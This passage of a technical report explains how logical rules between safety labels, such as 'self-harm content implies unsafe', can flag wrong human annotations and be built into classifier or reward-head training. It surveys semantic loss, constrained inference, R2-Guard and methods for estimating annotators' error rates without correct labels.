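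If exactly one of the four labels must be true, the record with four zeros becomes invalid. Any two valid records then differ on two labels, so the rule detects an error whenever a record has one wrong label, but it can't identify which label is wrong. Removing either label would fix a record marked as both "partial answer" and "refusal", and adding any of the four would fix a record with no label marked.

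Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Exploiting Ontology Structures and Unlabeled Data for Learning*, worked out how violations of the two rules relate to classifiers' errors. If a rule has no exceptions, the share of items on which the predictions break it can't be higher than the share with at least one wrong prediction. For the "exactly one" rule, the share with a wrong prediction is also at most twice the share that break the rule, so if 3% of items break it, at most 6% have a wrong prediction. This second limit requires that no category accounts for more than a third of the items or of the predictions, and that the classifiers use separate evidence that is independent once the true category is fixed.

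Classifiers that always answer "no" never break an "at most one" rule, however many errors they make. Balcan and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting how often the classifiers may answer "no" to everything and how often they may choose any one category.

The independence assumption fails badly when annotators choose from a menu. Someone who clicks "refusal" instead of "partial answer" changes two labels at once, from 0100 to 0010, and the record stays valid. A menu that requires one choice therefore produces no violations, whatever the error rate. Four separate yes-or-no questions would expose many slips, but annotators would need more time. Alternatively, a developer can keep the menu and connect it to labels collected elsewhere, for example with a rule that a full answer can't also be a clean refusal.

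### Tests with surveys and databases

An experiment from Spain shows how unevenly rules protect different entries. In the same United Nations volume, Garcia Rubio and Peirats Cuesta of the national statistical institute describe a simplified labor survey with seven questions and 202,500 possible answer combinations. Sixteen rules left 7,821 of them valid, about 4%, compared with 31% in the self-harm example. They made a file of valid records, added random errors, and had a program correct the violations by the fewest-changes method.

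The program did best on employment status, which determines which questions a person must answer next. For example, someone without a job must leave "occupation" blank. The researchers planted 6,504 errors in employment status, and the program changed that entry 6,495 times, restoring its original distribution almost exactly. They planted 6,620 errors in "branch of activity", which had much weaker links to the other answers. The program changed that entry only 1,832 times, and its distribution ended up no closer to the original than if they had discarded every record that violated a rule.

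The rules about which questions apply are type checks. By the same logic, a label such as "refusal" would be well protected against errors if annotators answered several follow-up questions only for refusals. But the result also depended on a complete set of rules. In an earlier run that accidentally omitted two rules, the corrected distributions for employment status and for whether people were looking for another job were worse than if the researchers had discarded the flagged records.

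Results on databases vary even more. *HoloDetect* (2019) compares methods of finding wrong entries, one of which flags every entry involved in a violation.

| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Errors found | Flagged entries that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | Planted | 99.8% | 49.7% |
| Soccer | Planted | 84.6% | 3.9% |
| Hospital | Planted | 37.2% | 3.0% |
| Food (inspections) | Real | 0% | 0% |
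| Animal (captures) | Real | 0% | 0% |

The two zeros are for the datasets with real errors. Five datasets are too few for a general conclusion, and another set of rules might have found more. Still, a developer who tests rules by flipping random labels in human feedback should expect better results than the rules would get on annotators' real mistakes.

The figures in the last column are low largely because the rules can detect an error without locating it. If two records share a zip code but list different cities, the method flags all four entries, though perhaps only one is wrong. *HoloDetect* also reports results from using the HoloClean program to repair the violations and counting only the entries it changed as errors. On Hospital, the share of flagged entries that were wrong rose from 3% to 95%, and the method still found 35% of the errors. On Adult, the share rose from 50% to 89%,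 but the share of errors found fell from almost 100% to 39%. The repair step didn't help on Soccer because the rules had flagged so many correct entries that the program had few clean ones to learn from.

### How often a flag is right

If a rule has no exceptions, any set of labels that violates it includes at least one wrong label. But many useful rules have exceptions. For example, a crisis line might ask a chatbot for training material that describes methods of self-harm, so staff can recognize them. A safety policy could reasonably label the answer safe, even though that label breaks the rule that self-harm instructions are unsafe.

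Suppose a developer checks 10,000 items against the rules, which flag 60% of the mislabeled items and also the 2% of correctly labeled items that are legitimate exceptions. The share of flags that are correct then depends heavily on how common labeling errors are.

| | 5% of items wrong | 1% of items wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a wrong label | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong items flagged | 300 | 60 |
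| Correct items flagged | 190 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 23% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the items are correct in both cases. With fewer errors to find, the same false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. In general, if e is the share of wrong items, d the detection rate and x the share of correct items that are exceptions:

share of flags that are right = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·x)

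With these values of d and x, half the flags are right when about 3.2% of items are wrong.

These calculations assume that the 60% rate applies to the errors annotators make, which the database results give reason to doubt. They also count a flag as right if any label in the record is wrong. If each flag points to two labels and only one is wrong, only about 31% of the highlighted labels are wrong in the 5% case. The calculations also assume that all the other entries in the record are correct. In the proposal, many of those entries would be predictions, and a wrong prediction that conflicts with a correct human label causes a false alarm, just as an exception does. If this happened to another 3% of the correct items, the share of flags that are right would fall from 61% to 39%.

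Low shares like these are common in survey work. Statistics Canada reports in its quality guidelines that the share of query edits (warnings about suspicious entries) that uncover real errors is often as low as 20–30%. It also warns that these checks can't find small errors that people make consistently.

Even if only 23% of flagged items are wrong, the flags can still help a human reviewer. When 1% of all items are wrong, 100 random items contain about one error, while 100 flagged items contain about 23. A program that automatically changed every flagged item would fix at most 60 items and spoil 198 correct ones. If 5% of all items were wrong, it would spoil 190 and fix up to 300, reaching 300 only if it always changed the right label.

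*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about a method that lowers a classifier's scores for outputs that break a rule. The method can improve a trained classifier's average log loss only if the classifier breaks the rule more often than the correct labels do. If 2% of correct labels break the rule, the method could help a classifier that gives rule-breaking outputs an average probability of 5%, but not one that gives them 1%.

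When errors are rare, reducing the exceptions often helps more than catching more errors. In the 1% case, rules that detected every wrong item would raise the share of flags that are correct from 23% to only 34%, while halving the exceptions would raise it to 38%. For the crisis line, the developer could add a label for training material and exempt those answers from the rule. Annotators could get that label wrong too, and a wrong "yes" would hide the violation.

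## How are the rules built into the training of many classifiers or reward heads?

The previous section treated every label as a yes or no, but a classifier gives a probability, so the rules have to work with predictions such as "90% likely to be self-harm content". Developers can penalize predictions that break the rules during training, design a network whose predictions cannot break them, or correct the predictions afterward. Some methods that make a classifier more consistent also remove the contradictions that would reveal a wrong label.

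### One network with an output for each concept

The usual design is the one described earlier for reward heads, with one head for each concept on a shared network. For concept classifiers, the function σ turns the score of head k into a probability:

p_k = σ(w_k · f(x, y))

Each "yes" from an annotator adds −ln p_k to the training loss, and each "no" adds −ln(1 − p_k). Missing labels add nothing, so an answer with a single label can still help train the shared part.

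Heads that share a network don't necessarily learn different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on a modified version of HH-RLHF. A network with two heads did better than one that received the name of the objective as part of its input. But when every helpfulness label came from an ordinary request and every harmlessness label from an attempt to provoke bad behavior, both designs failed on the opposite combinations, with accuracy just below 55%. Concept classifiers could fail similarly. If nearly all the unsafe answers in the training data are about self-harm, the heads for "unsafe" and "self-harm content" may learn the same features. They would then almost always agree, so a rule connecting them would catch few labeling errors.

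When a reward head learns from preference pairs, adding the same amount to the scores of both answers to a prompt leaves the predicted preference unchanged, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. A harmlessness score of −2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is harmful. Before applying a rule to such scores, developers would have to calibrate them on answers with yes-or-no labels.

### A penalty for breaking the rules

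Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced a penalty called *semantic loss*. It treats the heads' outputs for an answer as independent probabilities and calculates the chance that the labels satisfy the rules. For each permitted combination of labels, it multiplies p_k for every "yes" and 1 − p_k for every "no". It then adds up the results:

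semantic loss = −ln(total probability of the permitted combinations)

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × semantic loss

The weight λ controls how strongly the rules affect training. Suppose the network gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being self-harm content and a 0.6 probability of being unsafe. Under the rule that all self-harm content is unsafe, the only forbidden combination is self-harm content that isn't unsafe. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.64 ≈ 0.45.

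Training can reduce this loss by lowering the first probability or raising the second, and here it mostly raises the second. The push on the score that goes into σ is six times as strong for "unsafe" as for "self-harm content". In general, when two predictions conflict, training changes the less confident one more, even if that one is correct.

The penalty doesn't need labels, so it helps most where they are scarce. Xu and colleagues tested it on pictures of clothing, with the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one of ten categories. With 100 labeled pictures, the penalty raised accuracy from 69% to 87%. With the full set of labels, accuracy was about 90% either way. They explain similar results on handwritten digits by noting that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, and because those labels obey the rule, almost no penalty remains.

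They also trained a network to predict how people ranked four kinds of sushi, given each person's ranking of six others. Without the penalty, only 3% of its outputs were possible rankings, because it often put two kinds in the same place. With the penalty, 55% were possible rankings, though about three-quarters of those were still wrong. The share of completely correct rankings rose from 1% to 14%, while accuracy on the individual labels fell from 76% to 72%.

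Researchers disagree about how much harm the independence assumption does. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier example were reversed, with 0.6 for self-harm content and 0.9 for "unsafe". These numbers are compatible with the rule, since all the self-harm content could be unsafe. Independence still implies a 6% chance of a violation, and the network can remove the resulting penalty only by becoming more certain about at least one label. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) criticizes semantic loss for producing overconfident predictions. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) defends the assumption and presents semantic loss as the standard loss for classifiers with logical formulas in place of classes. Overconfidence would be a problem for label checking, because a program that ranks suspicious labels by probability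 needs realistic probabilities.

### Networks that cannot break the rules

A network trained with a penalty for breaking the rules can still give answers that break them. In the tests of semantic loss in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), for example, each yes-or-no output becomes a "yes" when its probability passes 0.5, even if the outputs together break the rules.

An early way to rule out such answers was the hierarchy-and-exclusion graph, which Deng, Ding and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, proposed in 2014. Arrows in the graph stand for subsumption, and plain lines for exclusivity. The network gives each label a score, and each permitted combination receives the weight

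exp(sum of the scores of its "yes" labels)

Forbidden combinations get a weight of zero. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. As a result, "husky" can never be more probable than "dog", and the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" can never add up to more than 1.

The graph lets broad labels help train narrow ones. Deng and colleagues took 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories and replaced 90% of the labels with broader ones, such as "dog" for "husky". The network with the graph still identified the narrow category 55.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a network trained on all the original labels and 9.3% for independent classifiers. But a network that wrongly treated all the labels as mutually exclusive reached 52.9%, so much of the graph's advantage over independent classifiers came from mutual exclusivity rather than from the exact rules.

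Developers can also use the graph to check the rules themselves. Suppose a developer writes that every partial answer is both a refusal and a compliant answer, and that those two labels exclude each other. No item could then be a partial answer, and every correct use of that label would look like an error. Deng and colleagues proved that a program can find all such unusable labels by checking whether a label excludes any of the broader labels above it, or whether any two of those broader labels exclude each other.

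Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, built a simpler network for subsumption, called C-HMCNN. Its last layer sets each broad label to the highest probability among its own head and the heads of all the narrower labels:

P(unsafe) = max(h_unsafe, h_self-harm, h_instructions)

Here h is a head's raw output. A broad label can never be less probable than a narrower one, so no threshold can produce a violation.

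This layer needs a special training loss. For example, an unsafe answer that has nothing to do with self-harm might get raw outputs of 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.3 for "self-harm content". The layer copies the 0.3 to "unsafe". Training with an ordinary loss would raise that number by increasing the output for "self-harm content", even though the correct label there is "no", and would leave the head for "unsafe" unchanged. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz solved this with a loss that counts a narrow label's output toward a broad "yes" only if the correct narrow label is also "yes". Training then raises the output for "unsafe" and lowers the one for "self-harm content".

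An extended version of the network also handles rules with several conditions, including negative ones. For example, a scan that shows the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show the lower part. These rules can only add labels, so the design doesn't directly fit exclusivity, which requires removing one.

*To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* compares the approaches on a task that involves classifying two items and identifying the relations between them. The rules made ten classes mutually exclusive and checked types on five relations. The four datasets were artificial, each with 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples. DeepProbLog is an older system that connects a neural network to a logic program.

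| Method | Predictions that obey the rules | Predictions with every label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1–31% | 6–31% |
| Semantic loss | 98–100% | 6–31% |
| DeepProbLog | about 100% | 2–5% |
| Built-in rule layer | 100% | 22–50% |

The built-in layer works like the 2014 graph but can represent more complicated dependencies between labels. It was the only method that clearly increased the number of fully correct predictions. Semantic loss made nearly all the predictions consistent without making more of them correct, and DeepProbLog's predictions were consistent but almost always wrong. The consistency figures may be unreliable, because in two datasets the plain network had more fully correct predictions than consistent ones, which should be impossible if the correct labels always obey the rules.

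Semantic loss and the built-in rule layer can require a lot of computation when there are many labels, because the number of permitted combinations can grow exponentially. C-HMCNN avoids this problem because its layer only takes a maximum. The 2014 graph also requires little computation when no rules connect the labels or when all the labels exclude one another. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of combinations by assuming that items with similar internal representations probably share a label. This improved three existing systems by up to 8%, 48% and 53% across 16 benchmarks. According to a short review in *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026), the results of training with rules can also depend on how people specify the rules,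 and a network can satisfy the rules without learning the intended concepts.

### Correcting predictions afterward

*Constrained inference* applies the rules to the predictions of a trained network. The hard version removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. For independent heads, this gives the same result as the formula for the 2014 graph. The soft version multiplies the probability of a forbidden combination by e^(−μ) before rescaling. The rule has no effect at μ = 0, and as μ grows, the result approaches that of the hard version.

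Kang and Li (2024), in *R2-Guard*, used soft rules to detect unsafe text. Their rules include the two subsumption rules of the running example. Separate classifiers first estimate the probability of each category. The system then gives each combination of labels a weight:

weight = product of the classifiers' probabilities × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The final probability of "unsafe" is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations in which "unsafe" is true. In one example, the rules raised this probability from 0.48 to 0.63.

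Across six datasets, the system scored an average of 0.869 on a measure of how well it separated safe from unsafe text, where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest probability from the same classifiers scored 0.816. The system scored higher on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.11. However, it also learned how much weight to give each rule, while the simpler method learned nothing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logic. It does show that connections between safety categories can improve a prediction about the broad label, which is what the label check needs.

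### How joint prediction flags a human label

Suppose an annotator has marked an answer "unsafe: no". Heads trained without that answer give it a 0.45 probability of being unsafe and a 0.9 probability of being self-harm content. The 0.45 slightly favors the annotator's label, so on its own it is no reason to suspect the label. But the table includes the rule that self-harm content is unsafe.

| Self-harm content | Unsafe | Probability before the rule | Probability after the rule |
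|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 | 0.09 |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 | 0.11 |

The permitted combinations add up to 0.505. Dividing each by this total raises the probability of "unsafe" to 0.45 / 0.505 = 0.89. The annotator's label now has a probability of 0.11, so the program flags it. With a soft rule and μ = 2, the probability of "unsafe" would be 0.79, which might still be high enough to flag the label. Taking the maximum, as C-HMCNN does, would give 0.90.

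The flag depends almost entirely on the self-harm head. If that head is wrong, the annotator's label may be right. If the self-harm probability were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the rule would raise "unsafe" only to 0.62.

The calculation can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose ten narrow categories all imply "unsafe" and each has a probability of 0.1. If the calculation treats them as independent, the rules raise "unsafe" from 0.45 to 0.70, although no single category looks likely. But in a shared network, one alarming word might account for all ten small probabilities. A developer should therefore test the combined probabilities against labels that reviewers have checked carefully, not just the accuracy of each head.

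A type check needs a third value, "not applicable". One solution is to train the "judgmental" head only on refusals, so that it gives the probability that an answer is judgmental if it is a refusal. If an answer has a 0.3 probability of being a refusal and the "judgmental" head gives 0.8, the probabilities are 0.24 for "yes", 0.06 for "no" and 0.70 for "not applicable". The program would flag an annotator's entry of "no" for "judgmental refusal" because its probability is only 0.06.

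### Why the network must not have seen the label

In the example, the heads had not trained on the answer in question. A large network can memorize its training labels, including the wrong ones. If the network had trained on the annotator's "no", it might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.45. The same calculation would then raise "unsafe" only to 0.17, and the wrong label would go undetected. The rule would also lower the one correct prediction, the probability of self-harm content, from 0.9 to 0.15.

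The standard solution is *held-out prediction*. A developer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a network on four of them and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every answer a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on its labels. Confident learning, a common way to find label errors without rules, also uses held-out predictions.

With a shared network, the whole answer and any near-copies should stay out of training, not just the label under suspicion. The answer's other labels also shape the shared part of the network, and an annotator who misread the answer may have got several of them wrong. Holding out the answer still doesn't protect against a bias that most annotators share, because the network learns it from the other answers.

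### What theory proves about penalties and corrections

In their 2023 analysis of label constraints, Wang and colleagues compare penalties with constrained inference. They define a classifier's risk as the average probability it gives to wrong outputs, and its violation as the average probability it gives to forbidden ones. A penalty narrows the range of classifiers that training might produce, which reduces the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This is useful when labels are scarce but there are plenty of unlabeled items on which to measure violations.

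The cost is a possible bias toward a worse classifier. Let ρ be the weight of the penalty. Even with unlimited data,

risk with the penalty ≤ lowest possible risk + ρ × (V_best − V_min)

where V_best is the violation of the classifier with the lowest risk, and V_min is the lowest violation that any available classifier can achieve. If V_best is 5%, V_min is zero and ρ is 0.2, the penalty can add up to one percentage point to the risk. Wang and colleagues prove that some problems reach this limit even when the rule has no exceptions. The bias disappears if the most accurate classifier also has the lowest violation, which is more plausible for a large network than for a small one.

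For constrained inference, they show how much a soft rule is guaranteed to reduce the average log loss:

reduction ≥ V × (1 − e^(−μ)) − μ × E

Here V is the classifier's violation and E is the share of items that are legitimate exceptions. With V at 5% and E at 2%, the guaranteed improvement is largest when μ is about 0.9. At μ = 3 it is negative, so the correction might do harm. A hard rule gives every exception zero probability, which makes the log loss infinite. If the rule has no exceptions, a hard rule is best, and the improvement equals the average semantic loss of the original predictions.

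A penalty during training makes the network less likely to violate the rules. If developers instead apply a hard rule during both training and prediction, the network's raw outputs can give forbidden combinations a high probability without increasing the training loss, because the rule removes those combinations. These raw outputs are therefore poor evidence that a human label is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also prove that when a rule has exceptions, later correction can't improve a classifier trained with a strong enough penalty. If the exception rate is 2% and V_min is zero, a penalty weight ρ of 50 or more guarantees this, though a smaller weight may be enough. These theorems concern the accuracy of a classifier trained on correct labels, so they don't predict how many wrong labels a rule check would find.

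### How early enforcement hides errors

The comparison on artificial data shows how a penalty can make errors harder to find. On one of the four datasets, only 29% of the plain network's predictions obeyed the rules, so a rule check would have flagged the other 71%. Adding semantic loss raised the share of predictions that obeyed the rules to 99%, so the check would have flagged less than 1%, but the share that were completely correct stayed at 13%.

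Wrong human labels can also damage the heads that should expose them. Suppose C-HMCNN trains on an answer with the correct label "self-harm content: yes" and the wrong label "unsafe: no", and its raw outputs are 0.9 for self-harm content and 0.45 for unsafe. The layer copies the 0.9 to "unsafe", so the wrong label pushes the self-harm head's output down with a strength of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while the correct label pushes it up with a strength of only 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1. The two pushes balance when the output reaches 0.5. If the annotator had recorded only "unsafe: no", no label would push the output up, and training would teach the self-harm head that the answer contains no self-harm content.

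This suggests training the heads without rules first, making held-out predictions, and applying the rules only when checking the labels. The program should also save the probability of each forbidden combination before removing it. In the flagging example, that probability was 0.495, a clear sign of conflict that doesn't appear in the corrected predictions. Once reviewers have fixed the labels, the developer can train a final classifier with the rules built in.

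However, heads for rare concepts may be too inaccurate without the rules. For those concepts, a developer could train a second set of heads with a weak penalty and compare both sets' flags on a sample of answers that reviewers have checked. None of the experiments described here tested which approach finds more wrong labels.

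## When labels conflict, how can one tell which is wrong?

A conflict between a human label and a classifier's prediction doesn't show which of the two is wrong, but it helps to know how often each source makes mistakes. Suppose an annotator has marked an answer "unsafe: no", while a classifier reports self-harm content. The annotator is wrong about "unsafe" 20% of the time, and the classifier is wrong about self-harm content 5% of the time. There are two likely explanations:

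annotator wrong, classifier right: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19

annotator right, classifier wrong: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

The odds are nearly five to one against the human label. If the annotator's error rate were 5% and the classifier's were 15%, the odds would be more than three to one in favor of the human label. This calculation assumes that the annotator and classifier make mistakes independently and that answers with self-harm content are as common as safe ones, and it ignores answers that are unsafe for another reason. If safe answers were nine times as common, the odds would favor the human label by almost two to one even in the first case.

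Measuring error rates normally requires correct labels, which are missing here. Emmanouil Platanios, Tom Mitchell and others who worked with data from NELL, the web-reading program, developed ways to estimate error rates without correct labels.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Two sources that give yes-or-no labels agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their error rates are e₁ and e₂,

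agreement rate = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows that three sources are enough to solve for the error rates, because the three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. For example, if annotators A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then the error rates of A, B and C are 10%, 20% and 30%.

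However, error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement. Reversing every true label would turn correct annotations into errors and errors into correct annotations, but the recorded annotations would stay the same. Statisticians say that the error rates are not *identifiable*, meaning that the data fit both solutions equally well. The 2014 method rules out the higher error rates by assuming that every source is right more than half the time.

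The assumption that classifiers make errors independently is harder to justify. On average, pairs of NELL's classifiers made the same mistake roughly nine times as often as independent classifiers would have, and some error rates calculated by assuming independence fell outside the possible range. The 2014 method therefore looks for the error rates that fit the observed agreement with as little dependence as possible.

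Agreement is also weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016), in a second article called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the example of asking ten people a political question. If eight give the same answer, their agreement means less if all eight belong to the same party. In the extreme case, copies of one classifier always agree, whether they are right or wrong.

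### Adding exclusivity and subsumption

A third article with the same main title added logical rules. In it, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimate two sets of unknowns together: the true label of every item for every concept, and each source's error rate for each concept. The only inputs are the sources' labels, which can be probabilities, and the rules. Translated into the running example, the method uses four kinds of rule:

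- **Agreement:** if a source is not in error, the true label matches the source's label. If it is in error, the true label is the opposite.
- **Exclusivity:** if a source gives the label "clean refusal" and the answer is truly unsafe, the source is in error about "clean refusal".
- **Subsumption:** if a source gives the label "unsafe: no" and the answer truly contains self-harm content, the source is in error about "unsafe".
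- **Better than chance:** the true label matches the source's label. This rule can have a lower weight than the others.

"In error" refers to the source's error rate for a concept, which is shared by all the source's labels for that concept, rather than a separate yes or no for each item. An annotator who breaks a rule once in a thousand answers can therefore still have a low error rate, but one who breaks it constantly can't.

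### How soft logic turns the rules into one problem

To combine these rules, the method uses *probabilistic soft logic*, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. For a rule of the form "if A and B, then C", the distance from satisfying it is

distance = max(0, A + B − 1 − C)

If every value is 0 or 1, this gives ordinary logic. The distance is 1 when A and B are true and C is false, and 0 otherwise.

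In the subsumption rule for the annotator who entered "unsafe: no", A is the truth value of that entry, which is 1. B is the current estimate that the answer contains self-harm content, say 0.9, and C is the annotator's estimated error rate for "unsafe", say 0.1. The distance is 1 + 0.9 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the rule is far from satisfied.

The program could remove the conflict by raising the error rate to 0.9, or by lowering the estimate for self-harm content to 0.1, or by changing both partway. A higher error rate would violate agreement rules on the many other answers where this annotator's labels match everyone else's. A lower estimate for self-harm content would violate the agreement rules for the sources that reported it. To find the best compromise, the program minimizes

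sum over all rules of (weight × distance)

The distances can also be squared. Either way, the problem is *convex*, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best solution. The problem is convex because the sources' labels are fixed numbers, so each distance is either zero or a linear function of the unknowns. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) shows that the problem is the same whether the values between 0 and 1 approximate a yes-or-no problem or represent actual degrees of truth.

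Each combination of rule, source and item has its own distance, so there can be millions. Platanios and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving out rules that can't be violated and by solving only a sample of the remaining parts in each round. Their largest test took about ten minutes on a 2013 laptop, compared with about 100 minutes for the second-best method.

### Ruling out the reversed solution

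The agreement rules have the same identifiability problem as the 2014 method. Reversing every true label and replacing every error rate e with 1 − e turns each agreement rule into another one, so the total distance stays the same. Soft logic adds a second false solution. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. The midpoint between any solution and its reversal is 0.5 for every unknown, which satisfies every agreement rule perfectly.

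Platanios and colleagues note that exclusivity and subsumption can sometimes break the tie between a solution and its reverse because these rules are not symmetric. This works well when the rules connect true labels directly. Suppose seven categories exclude one another and a sparrow belongs only to "bird". If every label is reversed, the sparrow belongs to the other six categories instead, which violates 15 exclusivity rules, one for each pair. A pair of labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", where exactly one is always true, wouldn't help because reversal just swaps them.

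The 2017 rules are less effective because they connect a source's label to a true label and conclude that the source is in error. That conclusion is already true in the reversed solution, where good sources are almost always in error. Reversing the example above changes the estimate for self-harm content from 0.9 to 0.1 and the annotator's error rate from 0.1 to 0.9. The distance then falls from 0.8 to zero, so a genuine conflict favors the reversed solution. The exclusivity and subsumption rules also hold when every unknown is 0.5.

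The better-than-chance rules are therefore the main way to rule out the reversed and 0.5 solutions. They add a penalty equal to the gap between each source's label and the estimated true label. The reversed solution incurs this penalty for every label a source got right, and the 0.5 solution incurs half a point for every definite yes or no. If most labels are correct and these rules have enough weight, both solutions have a higher total penalty than the intended one. The article recommends giving these rules less weight than the others but doesn't specify a value.

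### What the tests found

The two main tests used 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers from NELL. In NELL-7, the classifiers sorted phrases into seven mutually exclusive categories, such as birds, fish and cities. NELL-11 had 11 categories and added subsumption rules, for example that every bird is an animal. Platanios and colleagues used the correct labels only to score the results. The other methods in the table ignore the logical rules, and the "best rival" is the one that did best in that column.

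| | NELL-7: deviation of error rates | NELL-7: label quality | NELL-11: deviation of error rates | NELL-11: label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.238 | 0.372 | 0.303 | 0.447 |
| Best rival | 0.229 | 0.452 | 0.291 | 0.477 |
| Method with rules | 0.152 | 0.508 | 0.180 | 0.615 |

The article's term "mean absolute deviation" is easy to misread because Platanios and colleagues define it in the published version as the sum of the differences across the classifiers, averaged over the categories. Dividing by six gives a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points per classifier on NELL-7, compared with 3.8 for the best rival. On NELL-11, the figures are 3.0 and 4.9 points.

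The article's results for ranking the classifiers from best to worst confirm that these figures are sums, because one method has a deviation of 12.0 and a single rank among six classifiers can be off by at most five. A random order would give about 11.7 on average, so the 2014 method, which scored between 10.8 and 12.0, ranked the classifiers about as well as chance. The method with rules scored 3.7 and 4.8, and the best rival scored 5.0 and 5.1.

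Label quality is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the estimated labels separate true members of a category from the rest. A perfect score is 1, so even 0.615 leaves many mistakes. A developer could reasonably use these labels to decide which human labels to review, but not to overwrite them automatically.

Platanios and colleagues never ran their method without the rules on NELL-7 or NELL-11, so none of these tests isolates the rules' contribution. One conference reviewer of *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) found it unsurprising that the only method with access to the rules did best. Platanios and colleagues write that the rules "partially" explain the improvement.

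The method also did well in tests without logical rules, which suggests that the rules were not the only reason for its accuracy. On NELL data with 15 categories and four classifiers, its error-rate estimates had a deviation of 0.0037, compared with 0.0042 for the best rival and 0.0047 for majority vote. It also estimated error rates best in a task matching brain scans to passages of a story. A reviewer suggested that the method may have benefited from using the classifiers' probabilities, which earlier methods might have reduced to yes or no. Another reviewer said the article explained how the method works but not why it did so well without rules.

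The method didn't always produce better labels than majority vote. On the full version of that 15-category data, its label quality was 0.965, compared with 0.999 for majority vote. In reply to the reviewers, Platanios and colleagues acknowledged that their classifier weights had worked worse there than equal weights. A third reviewer couldn't reconstruct the method from the article and suggested experiments on artificial data. Varying the number of rules and conflicts in such experiments would show how much the rules contribute.

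### Which label to ask a person about next

When the estimates remain uncertain, a reviewer has to decide, and the rules can help choose which label to ask about. In their work on active learning (choosing which labels to request), Platanios and colleagues also propose a score for labels connected by both exclusivity and subsumption. For each possible reply, a program fills in every label that follows from it and adds up how surprising the results are. The simplest measure of surprise is 1 minus the probability of the result. The score is the average of these totals, weighted by the probability of each reply.

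The table applies this to an answer that is probably either a clean refusal or unsafe.

| Label to check | Probability of "yes" | Other labels a "yes" settles | Other labels a "no" settles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.5 | All three | None | 0.95 |
| Unsafe | 0.4 | Clean refusal | Self-harm content, instructions | 0.98 |
| Self-harm content | 0.3 | Unsafe, clean refusal | Instructions | 0.89 |
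| Instructions | 0.2 | All three | None | 0.68 |

For "unsafe", a "yes" has a surprise of 0.6 and rules out a clean refusal, which adds 0.5. A "no" has a surprise of 0.4 and rules out self-harm content and instructions, which adds 0.3 and 0.2. The score is 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.98. "Clean refusal" is the most uncertain label, but "unsafe" scores slightly higher because either reply settles at least one other label. Platanios and colleagues show that this score approximates more of the information gained than uncertainty alone does, but they do not prove that the highest-scoring label is the most informative.

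In tests on eight data sets, including NELL phrases, satellite images and handwritten digits, the proposed selection methods reached nearly perfect label quality after fewer rounds of requests than choosing the most uncertain labels. Much of the benefit came from filling in the labels that followed from each reply, which helped every method, even random selection. Where all the labels excluded one another, choosing the label most likely to be true finished first, although it sometimes lagged in the early rounds.

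The new methods had little advantage over uncertainty sampling when the classifiers trained on many more negative examples than positive ones. These classifiers gave low probabilities, and when every probability is below 0.5, the label most likely to be true is also the most uncertain one. This could often happen with safety labels, because harmful answers are rare.

Every reply in these tests was correct because it came from the data set. A human reviewer who wrongly confirms "instructions" would introduce four errors, because the program would also fill in "self-harm content: yes", "unsafe: yes" and "clean refusal: no". These entries obey all the rules, so a later check wouldn't find the mistake. It would be safer to get a second opinion on replies that settle several labels and to record which entries the program filled in.

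### Applying the method to annotators and reward heads

None of these experiments used human feedback, so applying the method to it is an inference. The mathematics allows human sources, and Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell give crowd workers as an example. Each annotator could be a source, and so could each concept classifier or reward head that supplies calibrated, held-out probabilities.

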